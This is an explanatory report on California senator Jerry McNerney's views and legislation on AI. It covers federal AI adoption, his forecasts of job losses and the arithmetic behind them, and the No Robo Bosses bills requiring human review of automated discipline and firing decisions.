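# Jerry McNerney's views on AI risk, jobs and regulation

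## McNerney's career and what he said about AI in Congress

Jerry McNerney is a Democratic member of the California State Senate who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) as a lawmaker for most of a decade. In the US House of Representatives, he co-chaired the AI Caucus and wrote a law on how federal agencies should adopt AI. In the State Senate, he has carried bills on the use of AI in disciplining and firing workers (the No Robo Bosses Acts) and on outside assessments of AI safety (SB 813).

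McNerney came to politics from engineering. Born in Albuquerque, he earned three mathematics degrees at the University of New Mexico, including a doctorate, and worked in the energy industry for more than 20 years, where he helped develop wind turbines, according to the California State Senate's *Senator McNerney's Biography*. He told TheBridge, a network for people in technology and politics, that he started as a field engineer on some of the first modern windmills. He said the blades of one flew off in front of its investors, which taught him to expect the unexpected. In 2006, on his second attempt, he beat the seven-term incumbent Richard Pombo by 53 to 47 percent, according to a Pleasanton Weekly column, *Senator backs legislation to regulate AI*. He served in the House from 2007 to 2023 and did not run in 2022. He won a seat in the state Senate in November 2024. He chairs its Revenue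 and Taxation Committee and sits on other committees, including Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection.

### The Congressional AI Caucus

In the House, a caucus on a subject is an informal group of members with a common interest. The Committee on House Administration (2023), which registers these groups, notes that they have no legal identity and no authorized funds. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members, says a caucus cannot employ anyone, have separate office space or take money from outside groups, though members may assign their own staff to work on it. A caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, which is the job of committees, but it can bring in experts, brief members and their aides, and build support for bills.

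Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded the AI Caucus with the Democrat John Delaney in the Congress of 2017–18. McNerney took Delaney's place after Delaney left the House. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 24 caucus members in September 2019. In December 2019, McNerney said that about 15 members came to a typical meeting and that staff packed the room, as GovCIO Media & Research reported in *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*. When Olson retired, Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, became co-chair alongside McNerney. In a statement archived by Vote Smart, the two announced new vice chairs and launched AI Across America, a project meant to spread AI training and research to more parts of the country.

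The co-chairs' motto was "educate, then legislate", but in practice they did far more educating, partly because of how the House was organized. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told the September 2019 audience that seven committees shared technology issues and none was in charge of AI. An informal group that cut across the committees was clearly useful there, but it had to hand every bill to someone else.

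### The AI in Government Act

McNerney's main AI legislation in Congress was the AI in Government Act, which he introduced on 8 May 2019 with Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican. A bipartisan group of senators had their own version. McNerney's bill responded to agencies adopting AI separately, often without people who understood it. In the press release, *Reps. McNerney and Meadows Introduce Legislation to Advance Federal Government's AI Adoption* (2019), in Vote Smart's archive, he argued that agencies needed expertise both to get AI's benefits and to spot its harms.

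The text that the House passed, printed in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), gave the work to three agencies:

- The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, would house an AI Center of Excellence. Its specialists would advise agencies on buying and using AI, publish what each agency was trying, and convene people from government, industry and universities.
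- The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, had 270 days to send every agency a memorandum on AI, with a draft for public comment at 180 days. The memorandum had to recommend ways to remove barriers to AI use while protecting civil liberties and civil rights, and had to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory bias. Each agency then had 180 days to publish a plan for following it, or a written statement that it neither used AI nor expected to.
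- The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had 18 months to identify the skills that AI work needs, create or update a job category for it, and forecast how many such employees each agency would need in two and in five years.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on 14 September 2020. The Senate placed it on its calendar the next day, as LegiScan's *US HB2575* shows. It became law as part of the year-end spending package that the president signed on 27 December 2020, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI in Government Act of 2020*. The 2019 version included an advisory board of outside interests, but the text the House passed did not.

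The bill treats AI mainly as a tool that government should learn to use well. The Center's first listed purpose is to "facilitate the adoption" of AI. The bill puts no duty on private companies, which may help explain why Microsoft and Facebook endorsed it along with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Its safeguards work through guidance and published plans, so people harmed by an agency's software gained no new right to challenge it. McNerney told the House that the agency plans "must address privacy and civil liberties considerations". The passed text mentions civil liberties but does not contain the word "privacy", although his press release had listed privacy among the things agencies would have to uphold.

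His colleagues argued that the bill would make government more efficient. Michael Cloud, the Texas Republican who managed the debate for his party, cited a 2017 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that automation could save the government up to 1.2 billion hours of labor and $41 billion a year. Cloud said this would free staff for harder work. Savings that large could just as well mean fewer staff, but McNerney did not mention that possibility in his speech, although he was by then warning publicly about AI and jobs.

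The law was modest, but Congress had passed little else on AI at the time. Rob Portman, who co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus, called it the most significant AI policy change Congress had ever passed, in a statement archived by Vote Smart. The House text set the section on the Center to expire five years after enactment. In September 2025, GAO, Congress's audit agency, still listed the Center among the government-wide AI requirements in force.

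### The benefits he saw

McNerney's most quoted remarks on AI from these years come from a Politico event on 24 July 2019. MeriTalk's report on the event gives no year, but it describes the AI in Government Act, which he had introduced in May, as still stuck in committee, which dates the event to 2019. He said AI could do "tremendous public good", for example by improving diagnosis in health care, making cultivation more precise on farms, and tracking power flows in the energy sector so that people do not use too much. He tied the last two to climate change.

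McNerney knew the energy field from his own career. At a House Science Committee hearing on 26 June 2018, before he was co-chair, he asked how AI might make the electric grid more stable, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. By December 2019 he was saying that AI could transform health care, cities, transport and the grid, and that the federal government had the resources to "kickstart" it. At an event two days after the House vote, he said government was responsible for making sure people shared the opportunity equally, as The Hill reported in *Lawmakers call for expanded AI role in education, business to remain competitive* (2020). He also expected the Center of Excellence to help small businesses.

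### The dangers he named

McNerney raised job displacement by AI more consistently than any other topic. In 2018 he asked Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, what could be done about the uncertainty over AI's effect on employment. Persons said the government should collect better data. At the Politico event a year later, McNerney was more definite, saying that displacement was a risk but that AI could create more jobs than it displaced "if we do it correctly."

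He gave his reasons on 5 December 2019, at a conference that Federal Times (2019) covered. He said that every job has parts that AI can replace and parts that it cannot. He suggested identifying the parts that it cannot replace and using them in new opportunities as they arise. This is a sensible way to think about a single worker's skills, but it doesn't establish his July forecast. If software takes over half of what ten clerks do, five of them may be enough to do the rest. Whether the other five find work depends on how many new jobs appear and who is able to do them, and he expressed a conditional hope about that.

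Bias was his other regular theme. At a Science Committee hearing on AI ethics on 26 June 2019 he told Jack Clark, then of OpenAI, that he loved Clark's way of putting it, that AI encodes the values of its coders; the exchange is in the U.S. House of Representatives record. He placed the fault in the data as well as in the algorithms, and in 2020 called for transparency about data so that bias would not hurt one group more than another. In the TheBridge profile he said that lawmakers have to weigh how a new idea could affect people who are already vulnerable. Security got less of his attention, though in 2018 he did ask whether attackers would use AI as a weapon against infrastructure. (Persons replied that automated attacks on networks already existed and would grow more sophisticated.)

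McNerney made his most pessimistic statement about AI at a Science Committee hearing in September 2022, near the end of his time in the House. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he said he had "two big concerns". The first was that AI would take over more and more decisions from people, "pushing us more and more into irrelevance" and in a way dehumanizing us. The second was surveillance by autocratic governments and by businesses that want to steer what people buy. He added that some social media companies were using what they knew about people to direct them into political bubbles that might advocate violence.

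Both concerns are about gradual harm that people would do to themselves by delegating one decision after another, not about an AI system slipping out of human control. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, had raised loss of control at the same hearing, asking whether anyone was working to prevent a self-aware and ambitious machine. McNerney spoke later and did not follow up on it.

### The remedies he proposed

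When asked for a remedy, McNerney usually began with education. "My main goal is to educate Congress," he said in September 2019, adding that AI is scary to people who know little about it. He wanted more federal money for AI and more AI jobs in government. In June 2021 he joined a bill, announced by the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, to fund fellowships and traineeships for graduate students in the field. Much of this concerned competition with other countries. He wanted America to lead in AI, and when Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute proposed at the 2019 ethics hearing that tech companies waive trade secrecy, he answered that this would be difficult in practice, given China. Whittaker explained that the waiver would apply to independent auditors and researchers so they could look for bias and error, and McNerney thanked her and moved on.

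McNerney went further on AI rules than his Republican partner. At the September 2019 event, Olson asked for a "soft, soft touch" and trust in the private sector, while McNerney said that government needed to set standards for security and bias. In October 2020, he asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, could write data standards that would show the biases in each dataset and run a program to test algorithms for bias, as FedScoop reported in *AI Caucus could help generate support for much-needed legislation*. He also thought Congress needed a group of technical experts to advise it, and that reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory body that closed in 1995, would not be enough. In *Special Edition of Resoundingly Human Featuring Congressman Jerry McNerney* (Kilgore, 2020), he called for "guardrails" against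 job displacement and bias.

As a congressman, McNerney did not settle who would enforce the standards. NIST has no power to regulate, as its witness Elham Tabassi reminded the 2022 hearing. McNerney mostly asked about regulation and seldom argued for it. In 2018 he asked whether AI needed a new agency, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it did not. In 2022 he asked whether business would support a US law to regulate AI, and Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive rules premature. When he and Crenshaw discussed how to make ethics part of corporate culture, McNerney said he did not think Congress could regulate that.

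McNerney got an even weaker answer about his first big concern, machines taking over decisions. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, recommended education and retraining, which he called a great answer. But retraining employees doesn't give them a say in whether their employer hands a decision to software.

### Between Congress and Sacramento

After leaving the House, McNerney advised clients on AI and energy at the law firm Pillsbury and ran The AI Trust Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of AI. In March 2024, while running for the state Senate, he gave his views in a Roll Call op-ed, *Can AI be regulated?* (2024). The list of dangers had grown to include biological weapons and the question of whether AI would be "the end of humanity", alongside bias and mass unemployment, and he considered such worries legitimate. He had no faith in the moratorium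 on AI development that Elon Musk and others had called for a year earlier, because he doubted that tech moguls would follow it themselves.

He was nearly as doubtful about a federal law. Congress had tried and failed to pass a privacy law, partly because states with their own laws did not want them overridden. He expected the same problem with AI, on which states had already introduced more than 140 bills. He proposed international standards committees instead, each covering one area, such as bias, displacement or national security. Congress would fund the standards bodies and then require AI developers to comply, which his earlier proposals did not do.

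The plan depends on an act of Congress, though he had just spent several paragraphs explaining why Congress would struggle to pass one. He also expected "industry-created standards" to help control an industry whose leaders he did not trust to honor their own open letter. He argued that a provider that failed to meet the standards would find no buyers, in government or outside it. This pressure could work where the buyer bears the harm, but it is weaker where the harm falls on somebody else, such as an employee or a job applicant.

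Within months he was on the states' side of the preemption question. He arrived in the state Senate with a placeholder AI bill and said the effect on jobs was one of his biggest concerns. He also wanted to be sure that AI "doesn't act on its own in a way that would be destructive", according to *Lawmakers gear up for more debate on AI in the new session*, an article on his California State Senate website.

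## Job loss from AI

McNerney promoted a set of AI bills at his town hall in Dublin, California, on 6 August 2025, according to his office's *California Senator McNerney Speaks at Town Hall in Dublin*. He again named AI "displacing jobs and leading to unemployment" among his biggest concerns.

Tim Hunt, a Pleasanton Weekly columnist, called McNerney's comments there misguided. Hunt thought AI was guaranteed to displace workers, but he objected to the remedy because government regulation of AI worried him more than AI did. As an example, he blamed the ordering kiosks in California's fast-food restaurants on a wage set by a state commission. He didn't show that a lower wage would have kept the kiosks out, but his general point is fair. A rule that makes people more expensive to employ makes machines a better buy, and employers owe software none of the duties they owe their staff.

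At a state Senate hearing on AI and the labor market on 23 October 2025, McNerney argued that preventing displacement was in everyone's interest, because large numbers of displaced workers would bring social unrest and then political instability (transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Select Committee on Economic Development and Technological Innovation*, 2025). He cited a report that Amazon planned to double its sales by 2033 without adding US workers, and he put the effect at about 600,000 jobs replaced or never created. Layoff counts would not include the jobs that were never created. He also cited the 4,000 customer service jobs that Salesforce's chief executive said the company had cut because AI could do the work.

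### The argument of the op-ed

McNerney (2026), in *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen*, put numbers on these worries. The op-ed appeared on 18 March, and Pleasanton Weekly (2026) carried the full text. The argument runs as follows:

1. Investors value AI partly for its "labor savings". Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $500 billion on AI and data centers in 2026, in part, McNerney wrote, because they hope to cut labor costs.
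2. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the next five years.
3. That could leave 10 to 12 million people jobless and push unemployment above 10 percent, higher than in the Great Recession.
4. They would lose $720 billion to $960 billion a year in wages. Young graduates would default on student loans, credit would tighten, and restaurants and shops would lose customers and cut staff in turn, which would put the country on the road to recession.
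5. The Trump administration is not inclined to put guardrails on AI, so California must act.

The first premise is well supported. At the October hearing, Molly Kinder, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that full adoption of AI would save S&P 500 companies close to $1 trillion a year, mainly in labor costs. She said investors were pressing employers hard to cut costs. This shows that employers want AI to reduce their labor costs, but the actual savings may differ.

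The second premise rests only on Amodei's forecast. Amodei knows the technology well, but he also sells it and gains when customers believe it can do an employee's job. McNerney vouched for him by praising his refusal to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's model for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. That refusal may be a reason to trust Amodei's character, but it doesn't show that he can predict the labor market.

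### The arithmetic

McNerney calculated his wage range by multiplying 12 million jobs by salaries of $60,000 and $80,000. He left out his own lower estimate of 10 million jobs, which at $60,000 each would put the bottom of the range at $600 billion.

He also equated the loss to 3 to 4 percent of GDP, which implies a US economy of $24 trillion, roughly its size in 2021. GDP passed $30 trillion in 2025. On that base the loss is about 2 to 3 percent:

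| Jobs lost | Average salary | Lost wages per year | Share of a $30 trillion GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $60,000 | $600 billion | 2.0% |
| 10 million | $80,000 | $800 billion | 2.7% |
| 12 million | $60,000 | $720 billion | 2.4% |
| 12 million | $80,000 | $960 billion | 3.2% |

A bigger problem than the outdated base is that the comparison with GDP treats lost wages as lost output. If AI does these employees' work, the work still gets done, and the money that paid them goes to profits, AI suppliers or lower prices. The economy shrinks only if the people who gain that money spend or invest less of it than the people who lost it. They might well do so, since a shareholder is more likely to save an extra dollar than a 23-year-old with a student loan is. But McNerney described only the customers who stop spending and ignored where the money saved on wages goes.

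McNerney's unemployment figure holds only under the extreme assumption that nobody who loses a job to AI finds another within the five years or gives up looking. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so 10 to 12 million lost jobs would be 6 to 7 percent of it. Adding that to the existing unemployment rate of about 4 percent gives 10 to 11 percent.

If the 12 million losses instead came evenly, at 200,000 a month, and each person needed six months to find new work, about 1.2 million would be unemployed at any one time, adding 0.7 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If each search took two years, the increase would be just under 3 points. The rate would pass 10 percent only if the losses came within a short period or the jobs that people would normally move into disappeared as well.

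A lot depends on whether new jobs appear. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the US House with a master's degree in AI, told Fox Business that past technologies had ultimately created more jobs than they destroyed and that AI would do the same (*Lawmakers debate AI's impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow*). He still expected AI to displace workers, and wanted retraining and a safety net. McNerney hoped for something similar in 2019.

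By October 2025 McNerney doubted it, and he asked Kinder whether new jobs and higher wages would come without government intervention. She answered that even when total employment grows, the new jobs may not suit the people who lost the old ones or be near them, as happened when American factories closed. She added that some economists now expect job growth to be in worse, lower-paid work. Obernolte could be right about the total and millions of people could still end up worse off. This would have been a better argument for the op-ed than a scenario in which nobody finds work again.

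### The evidence so far

McNerney listed several signs that AI was already eliminating jobs. The country added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024, and lost 92,000 in February 2026. Entry-level job postings fell 35 percent between 2023 and 2025. The share of employees worried about losing work to AI rose from 28 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2026.

None of these figures shows that AI was the cause. McNerney himself wrote that many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and high interest rates for weak hiring. The fall in entry-level postings would be stronger evidence if postings for experienced staff had stayed steady, but he gave no such comparison. The survey shows only what workers fear. He answered the accusation of "AI washing", that companies blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons, with these same figures, which other causes could explain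 just as well.

He also left out a study that Kinder had told him about in October. She and the Yale Budget Lab had looked at the labor market since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. They did not find that people were leaving the occupations most exposed to AI, or that more of the unemployed came from those occupations. Kinder said the method would detect a whole house on fire but could miss a fire on one stove. McNerney accepted the result at the time ("Your research shows that major job losses haven't happened yet") and asked what warning signs to look for.

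He made the reasonable reply at the hearing that the big disruptions would come from AI combined with other technologies, such as factory robots and driverless trucks. Kinder agreed that robotics would speed up displacement, and stressed that her study was not a forecast.

The figures since March do not show an Armageddon. According to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the 200,000 a month that McNerney's scenario requires. Goldman also estimated that data centers had raised construction employment 319,000 above trend, though laid-off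 workers such as copywriters can't easily move into trades such as electrical work.

Goldman's count relies on what companies choose to announce, so AI washing inflates it and it leaves out jobs that employers quietly stopped filling. The count seems to be rising fast. In early 2026, the California Federation of Labor Unions put job cuts attributed to AI since 2023 at close to 72,000, in an argument reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, well over half of Goldman's total came in 2026.

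McNerney's case is stronger for young workers. Kinder's study did find disruption among them, consistent with a Stanford study of young people in exposed occupations, though she said her data did not prove AI was the cause. Bharat Chandar, an economist at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, discussed hiring trends at a town hall in July 2026. His research still indicated no widespread displacement, according to San José Spotlight, but he had signed a letter urging policymakers to act quickly. Michael Bernick, who used to run California's Employment Development Department, was less sure, telling Axios (2026) in June, "We just don't know."

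McNerney warned in the op-ed that people who can't get entry-level experience may never have a professional career. This claim is narrower than the headline figures and fits the evidence better. Kinder had been worrying about the same thing for a year. This could happen without a recession, even with unemployment at 4 percent, because employers can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off.

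### Replacement by AI and dismissal by AI

After warning of millions of lost jobs, McNerney offered SB 947, his second No Robo Bosses Act, as "an important first step". The bill covers how employers use software to fire or discipline people, but it does not stop them from replacing workers with AI. A manager can replace a call center's staff with a chatbot and still comply, because a person made the decision. Conversely, when an algorithm wrongly fires a warehouse worker, the company usually hires someone else, so the job still exists.

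McNerney described the bill accurately to other legislators. At a hearing on 8 April 2026, recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026), he said the choice was whether machines should make decisions that change people's lives. The previous October, Sara Flocks of the Labor Federation, which sponsored the bill, had explained to him the difference between tools that replace workers and tools that manage them, and said his earlier bill, SB 7, tried to address the second kind. When McNerney defended SB 7 that day, he assumed some workers would be displaced. He said a company that eliminates its human resources department "ought to have at least one or two human beings" to look over the automated decisions.

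SB 947 would barely reduce the 10 to 12 million job losses cited in the op-ed. It is still arguably a first step politically, because it brought AI in the workplace under state law with union backing.

### Keeping people in work

In Congress, McNerney had called retraining a great answer, but by October 2025 he no longer thought it was enough. He asked Tara Fournier, who was representing the Society for Human Resource Management, what companies owe the people they displace. She suggested training and help with the transition. He replied that companies would resist doing more than the minimum, and that new graduates were finding that the skills they had just learned were obsolete. "There has to be some compensation," he said, but he didn't say who would pay or how much. Kinder later told him that anyone relying on reskilling was "in big trouble".

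One of the op-ed's two ideas was to reward companies that hire and keep workers and use AI to make them more productive. As chair of the Senate's tax committee, McNerney is well placed to write this into law, but he gave no amount and no test for who would qualify. Those details matter because the state would pay for many jobs that employers meant to keep anyway, and a credit of, say, $5,000 a worker might tip a close decision but would not stop a company from automating a job to save a $60,000 salary. A federal bill from Sam Liccardo, a San Jose Democrat, would give tax credits for training and hiring people for the AI workforce, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). Training is easier to verify than a decision not to automate, but the credits would do little for someone whose current job is disappearing.

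The other idea, "preventing businesses from replacing people with machines", is far more drastic, and McNerney did not say how it would be done. A ban would have to define replacement to include jobs left empty when someone retires, and an employer could avoid the ban by moving the work to another state.

McNerney voted in committee on 20 April 2026 for SB 951, a layoff bill by another senator, Eloise Gómez Reyes (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 951*, 2026). At that stage the bill would have given workers at larger companies who lost their jobs to technology a first bid on other jobs there, which comes close to his goal of keeping people employed. Business groups said this would turn a notice law into a rehiring mandate, and that disclosing their technology would expose trade secrets.

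The final law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), dropped the first proposal. California already required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, meaning 50 or more people laid off within 30 days at a site that employs at least 75. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must now state how many jobs will be cut, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of system it is. The state will publish quarterly summaries.

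The law will produce some of the evidence that McNerney's op-ed lacked, but employers judge whether AI was a substantial cause of a layoff, and small layoffs don't count. Earlier versions also required a notice when a company permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. On hiring, the final law requires only a report from the Employment Development Department by January 2028, so the state will measure the hiring trend last, even though that trend has the best evidence.

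Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for that year, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), so California did act to some extent.

Members of Congress were proposing much larger measures than McNerney's. Bernie Sanders wanted a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them, and a bipartisan group of senators proposed better federal tracking of AI layoffs, according to Fortune (2026). In October, Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

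Bills are not laws, and McNerney's complaint was about the administration. But his scenario ends in a national recession, which a state has limited means to fight. A recession would reduce California's tax revenue just as more people needed help, and the state has to balance its budget, while the federal government can borrow.

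## Human oversight of decisions made by machines

McNerney's most repeated statement about AI is that it "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around." He said it when he presented SB 7, the first No Robo Bosses Act, in March 2025, and again in 2026 for its successor, SB 947. Both bills deal with automated decision systems (ADS), meaning software, often AI, that makes or supports decisions about people by scoring, ranking or recommending. He accepts the use of these systems at work but wants a "human in the loop", his phrase for a rule that a person must review or make decisions otherwise left to a machine.

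In Congress he had only warned about AI taking over people's decisions. In Sacramento he could write a rule about it.

### The harms he named and the evidence

McNerney wanted SB 7 to prevent mistaken firings, biased decisions, software that guesses at private traits, and punishment for things a worker has not yet done. He offered little evidence of his own. His office's *McNerney Introduces the ‘No Robo Bosses Act’ to Ensure Human Oversight* cites more than 550 "bossware" products and a survey in which 40 percent of workers had some form of automated task management. Those figures show how common the software is but don't measure how often it does harm. His office mentioned "examples" of mistaken firings but did not name any.

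Legislative staff cite the case of a Mr. Diallo, which the BBC reported in 2018, in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026). Diallo's entry pass failed when he arrived at work. The company's systems then locked him out, and he left the building under escort while his manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to work out that his previous manager, whom it had laid off, had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. Diallo lost three weeks' pay and eventually moved to another job. The case supports human control over automated firing, but it is weak evidence about AI because no AI had judged his work.

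The bill's union sponsors cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé site, in which 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those, or 12 percent of all the managers, let it make final decisions with no human input. But the decisions included raises as well as firings, and the survey did not measure how many were wrong.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes a hiring system that Amazon abandoned in 2015. The system had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and was excluding women. This supports McNerney's point in Congress that bias comes from the data as well as the code. But it is a poor argument for keeping a human in the loop, because someone checking one rejected résumé at a time could easily miss a pattern that shows up only across thousands of them.

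The evidence on prediction is better. Staff described a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups of workers likely to organize, and the sponsors described another that uses debts and spending habits to flag likely thieves. The UC Berkeley Labor Center found algorithms that predict whether workers will become pregnant, which is also an inference about a private trait. The Assembly analysis cites a 2023 study by Angelina Wang and colleagues, who examined 47 applications that predict individuals' behavior or outcomes and concluded that such tools often fall well short of their claimed benefits. This evidence supports a ban more than it supports human review, because when software predicts that someone will steal, there is no theft yet for a reviewer to check.

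McNerney's most specific example was ShiftKey, an app for nurses. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), he said the app tracks how often nurses accept shifts and how fast they respond, then offers them the lowest wage they are likely to take.

### SB 7 and the veto

The March 2025 version of SB 7 required human oversight of hiring, promotion, discipline and firing. It barred employers from inferring many traits, including immigration status, political beliefs, emotional state and credit history, and it let workers appeal.

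By September, the bill required a human reviewer only for discipline, firing and "deactivation" (shutting a gig worker out of an app), according to the final text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). Job applicants would learn only that an employer used an ADS. The bill had also dropped the appeal process and limited the rule on prediction to workers exercising their legal rights.

Employers still had to warn workers in writing 30 days before introducing an ADS that would affect them, and had to keep a list of every ADS in use. The notice rule covered decisions on schedules, task assignments and training as well as firings.

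Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to "the most innocuous tools". He also called its restrictions overly broad, singling out a ban on using customer ratings as the main input to an ADS. He added that new privacy regulations would partly cover automated firings, and that the state should see how they worked first.

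Newsom's complaint about notices was fair, because software that only helps draw up a shift schedule could have triggered one. He was less convincing when he said the bill failed to address misuse directly, since it would have required a person to review automated firings.

### What SB 947 requires

McNerney introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026 and said it addressed the governor's concerns. The bill dropped the advance notices, but its March version still restricted customer ratings and was stricter than SB 7 in several other ways. It required an independent investigation even when an ADS only assisted in a firing, banned all predictive analysis of workers' behavior, and let workers sue, but none of these provisions survived.

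Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), has these main rules:

- An employer may not rely solely on an ADS to discipline or fire an employee.
- An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews.
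- If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
- The employee must receive written notice with the decision, including a human contact, and may ask for a description of their own data that the ADS used.
- Employers may not use an ADS to infer characteristics that state civil-rights law protects, or to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights.

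The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Senator McNerney's office said employers would need human verification when they used an automated decision system "to assist" in a firing. The enacted rule is narrower, and a manager who gives a system's score 40 percent of the weight does not have to corroborate the score or notify the employee.

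The rule on prediction was also weakened by a change from "or" to "and". SB 7 would have barred employers from using an ADS to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action". SB 947 has "predict and take", so an employer that only lists likely union supporters may not break this clause until it acts on the list. Predicting who will quit or steal remains allowed. A companion law, AB 1883, restricts the use of AI to infer emotional states or collect neural data, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). Both practices were on McNerney's original list.

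Few of the cases that supporters cited would fall under SB 947. The law does not cover hiring, which was the problem at Amazon, or wage-setting, which was McNerney's complaint about ShiftKey. The sponsors also described Amazon Flex drivers, who can lose their work automatically after late deliveries. This is probably the closest example of a robo boss in the debate, but the drivers are independent contractors and the law covers only employees. Even Diallo would probably get no help, because the law applies to outputs such as scores and recommendations that come from AI or data analysis, and it excludes tools that manage identity and access.

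### An invented example

Suppose that software at a California warehouse counts the scans of a packer named Rosa, gives her a low productivity score and recommends firing her. But her scanner failed for six hours over two weeks, and the software logged those hours as idle.

| Stage | Neither bill | SB 7 | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flag | Existing law entitles her to a written description of any quota | She also gets a notice describing the ADS and the data it uses | No advance notice of the ADS |
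| The decision | The employer can simply follow the recommendation | A person must review the score and gather other relevant information, if any | A person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must drop a score that fails the check |
| After the firing | She may never learn that software was involved | She gets a notice, a contact and, on request, a copy of 12 months of her data | She gets a notice, a contact and, on request, a description of her data |

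Rosa would have had a better chance of finding the fault herself under SB 7 than under SB 947, because she would have known that gaps in scanning counted against her and could have obtained the log. But SB 947, unlike SB 7, specifies what the employer must do if the reviewer finds the score wrong.

The weak point in SB 947 is that the reviewer may corroborate the score with the same data that produced it. The scan log and the score both show six idle hours because both come from the broken scanner. A reviewer who asked Rosa's supervisor might learn that the scanner was broken, but either check appears to satisfy the law. The June version required an independent investigation, which would have made the reviewer more likely to ask the supervisor.

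If Rosa discovers the error after she has lost her job, neither bill gives her an appeal. Under SB 947 she can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who may investigate and order temporary relief. Once someone shows that an ADS played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps workers a great deal, since they can rarely examine the software. However, the clause that shifts this burden refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a leftover from an earlier draft, so Rosa's employer could argue that it doesn't apply to firings.

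### Cost and overlap

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 would burden businesses of every size and that any misstep would bring costly litigation. Cities and counties added that nobody had shown them examples of local governments misusing such tools.

The final law addresses much of this. Employers can describe the data instead of providing 12 months of records, and workers cannot sue. An employer can also avoid the corroboration rule by having a manager decide mainly on other evidence, which is what McNerney wants. The fine is $500 per violation, although the state can also seek punitive damages in court. If the state seldom goes to court, some employers may find it cheaper to risk the fine than to pay for careful reviews.

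The coalition also said the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias. This is a better argument than the one about cost, because managers have prejudices too. A supervisor who dislikes Rosa can confirm a bad score by citing his own bad evaluation of her, because the law lists evaluations as acceptable evidence.

Uber and Lyft said the bill duplicated rules on automated decisions that California's privacy agency had just adopted. But Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*) that there were "literally no rules of the road" for algorithmic management. That was an exaggeration, since her own center had noted in 2023 that state privacy law let workers see, correct and delete data that employers hold on them.

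But the right to see data doesn't include the right to have a person check a firing. Civil-rights law forbids firing Rosa for her race or disability, but it doesn't address a broken scanner. SB 947 overlaps with other laws mostly in its notice requirements. Employers who follow its notice rules are exempt from similar notices under other state laws, but businesses subject to the privacy agency's rules must still follow those.

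### Will the reviewer just agree?

McNerney's principle works only if the person in the loop is willing to overrule the software. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Reading scans is different from reviewing dismissals, but a human resources officer may know less about how the software fails than a radiologist knows about mammograms. The officer also works for the employer that chose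 the software.

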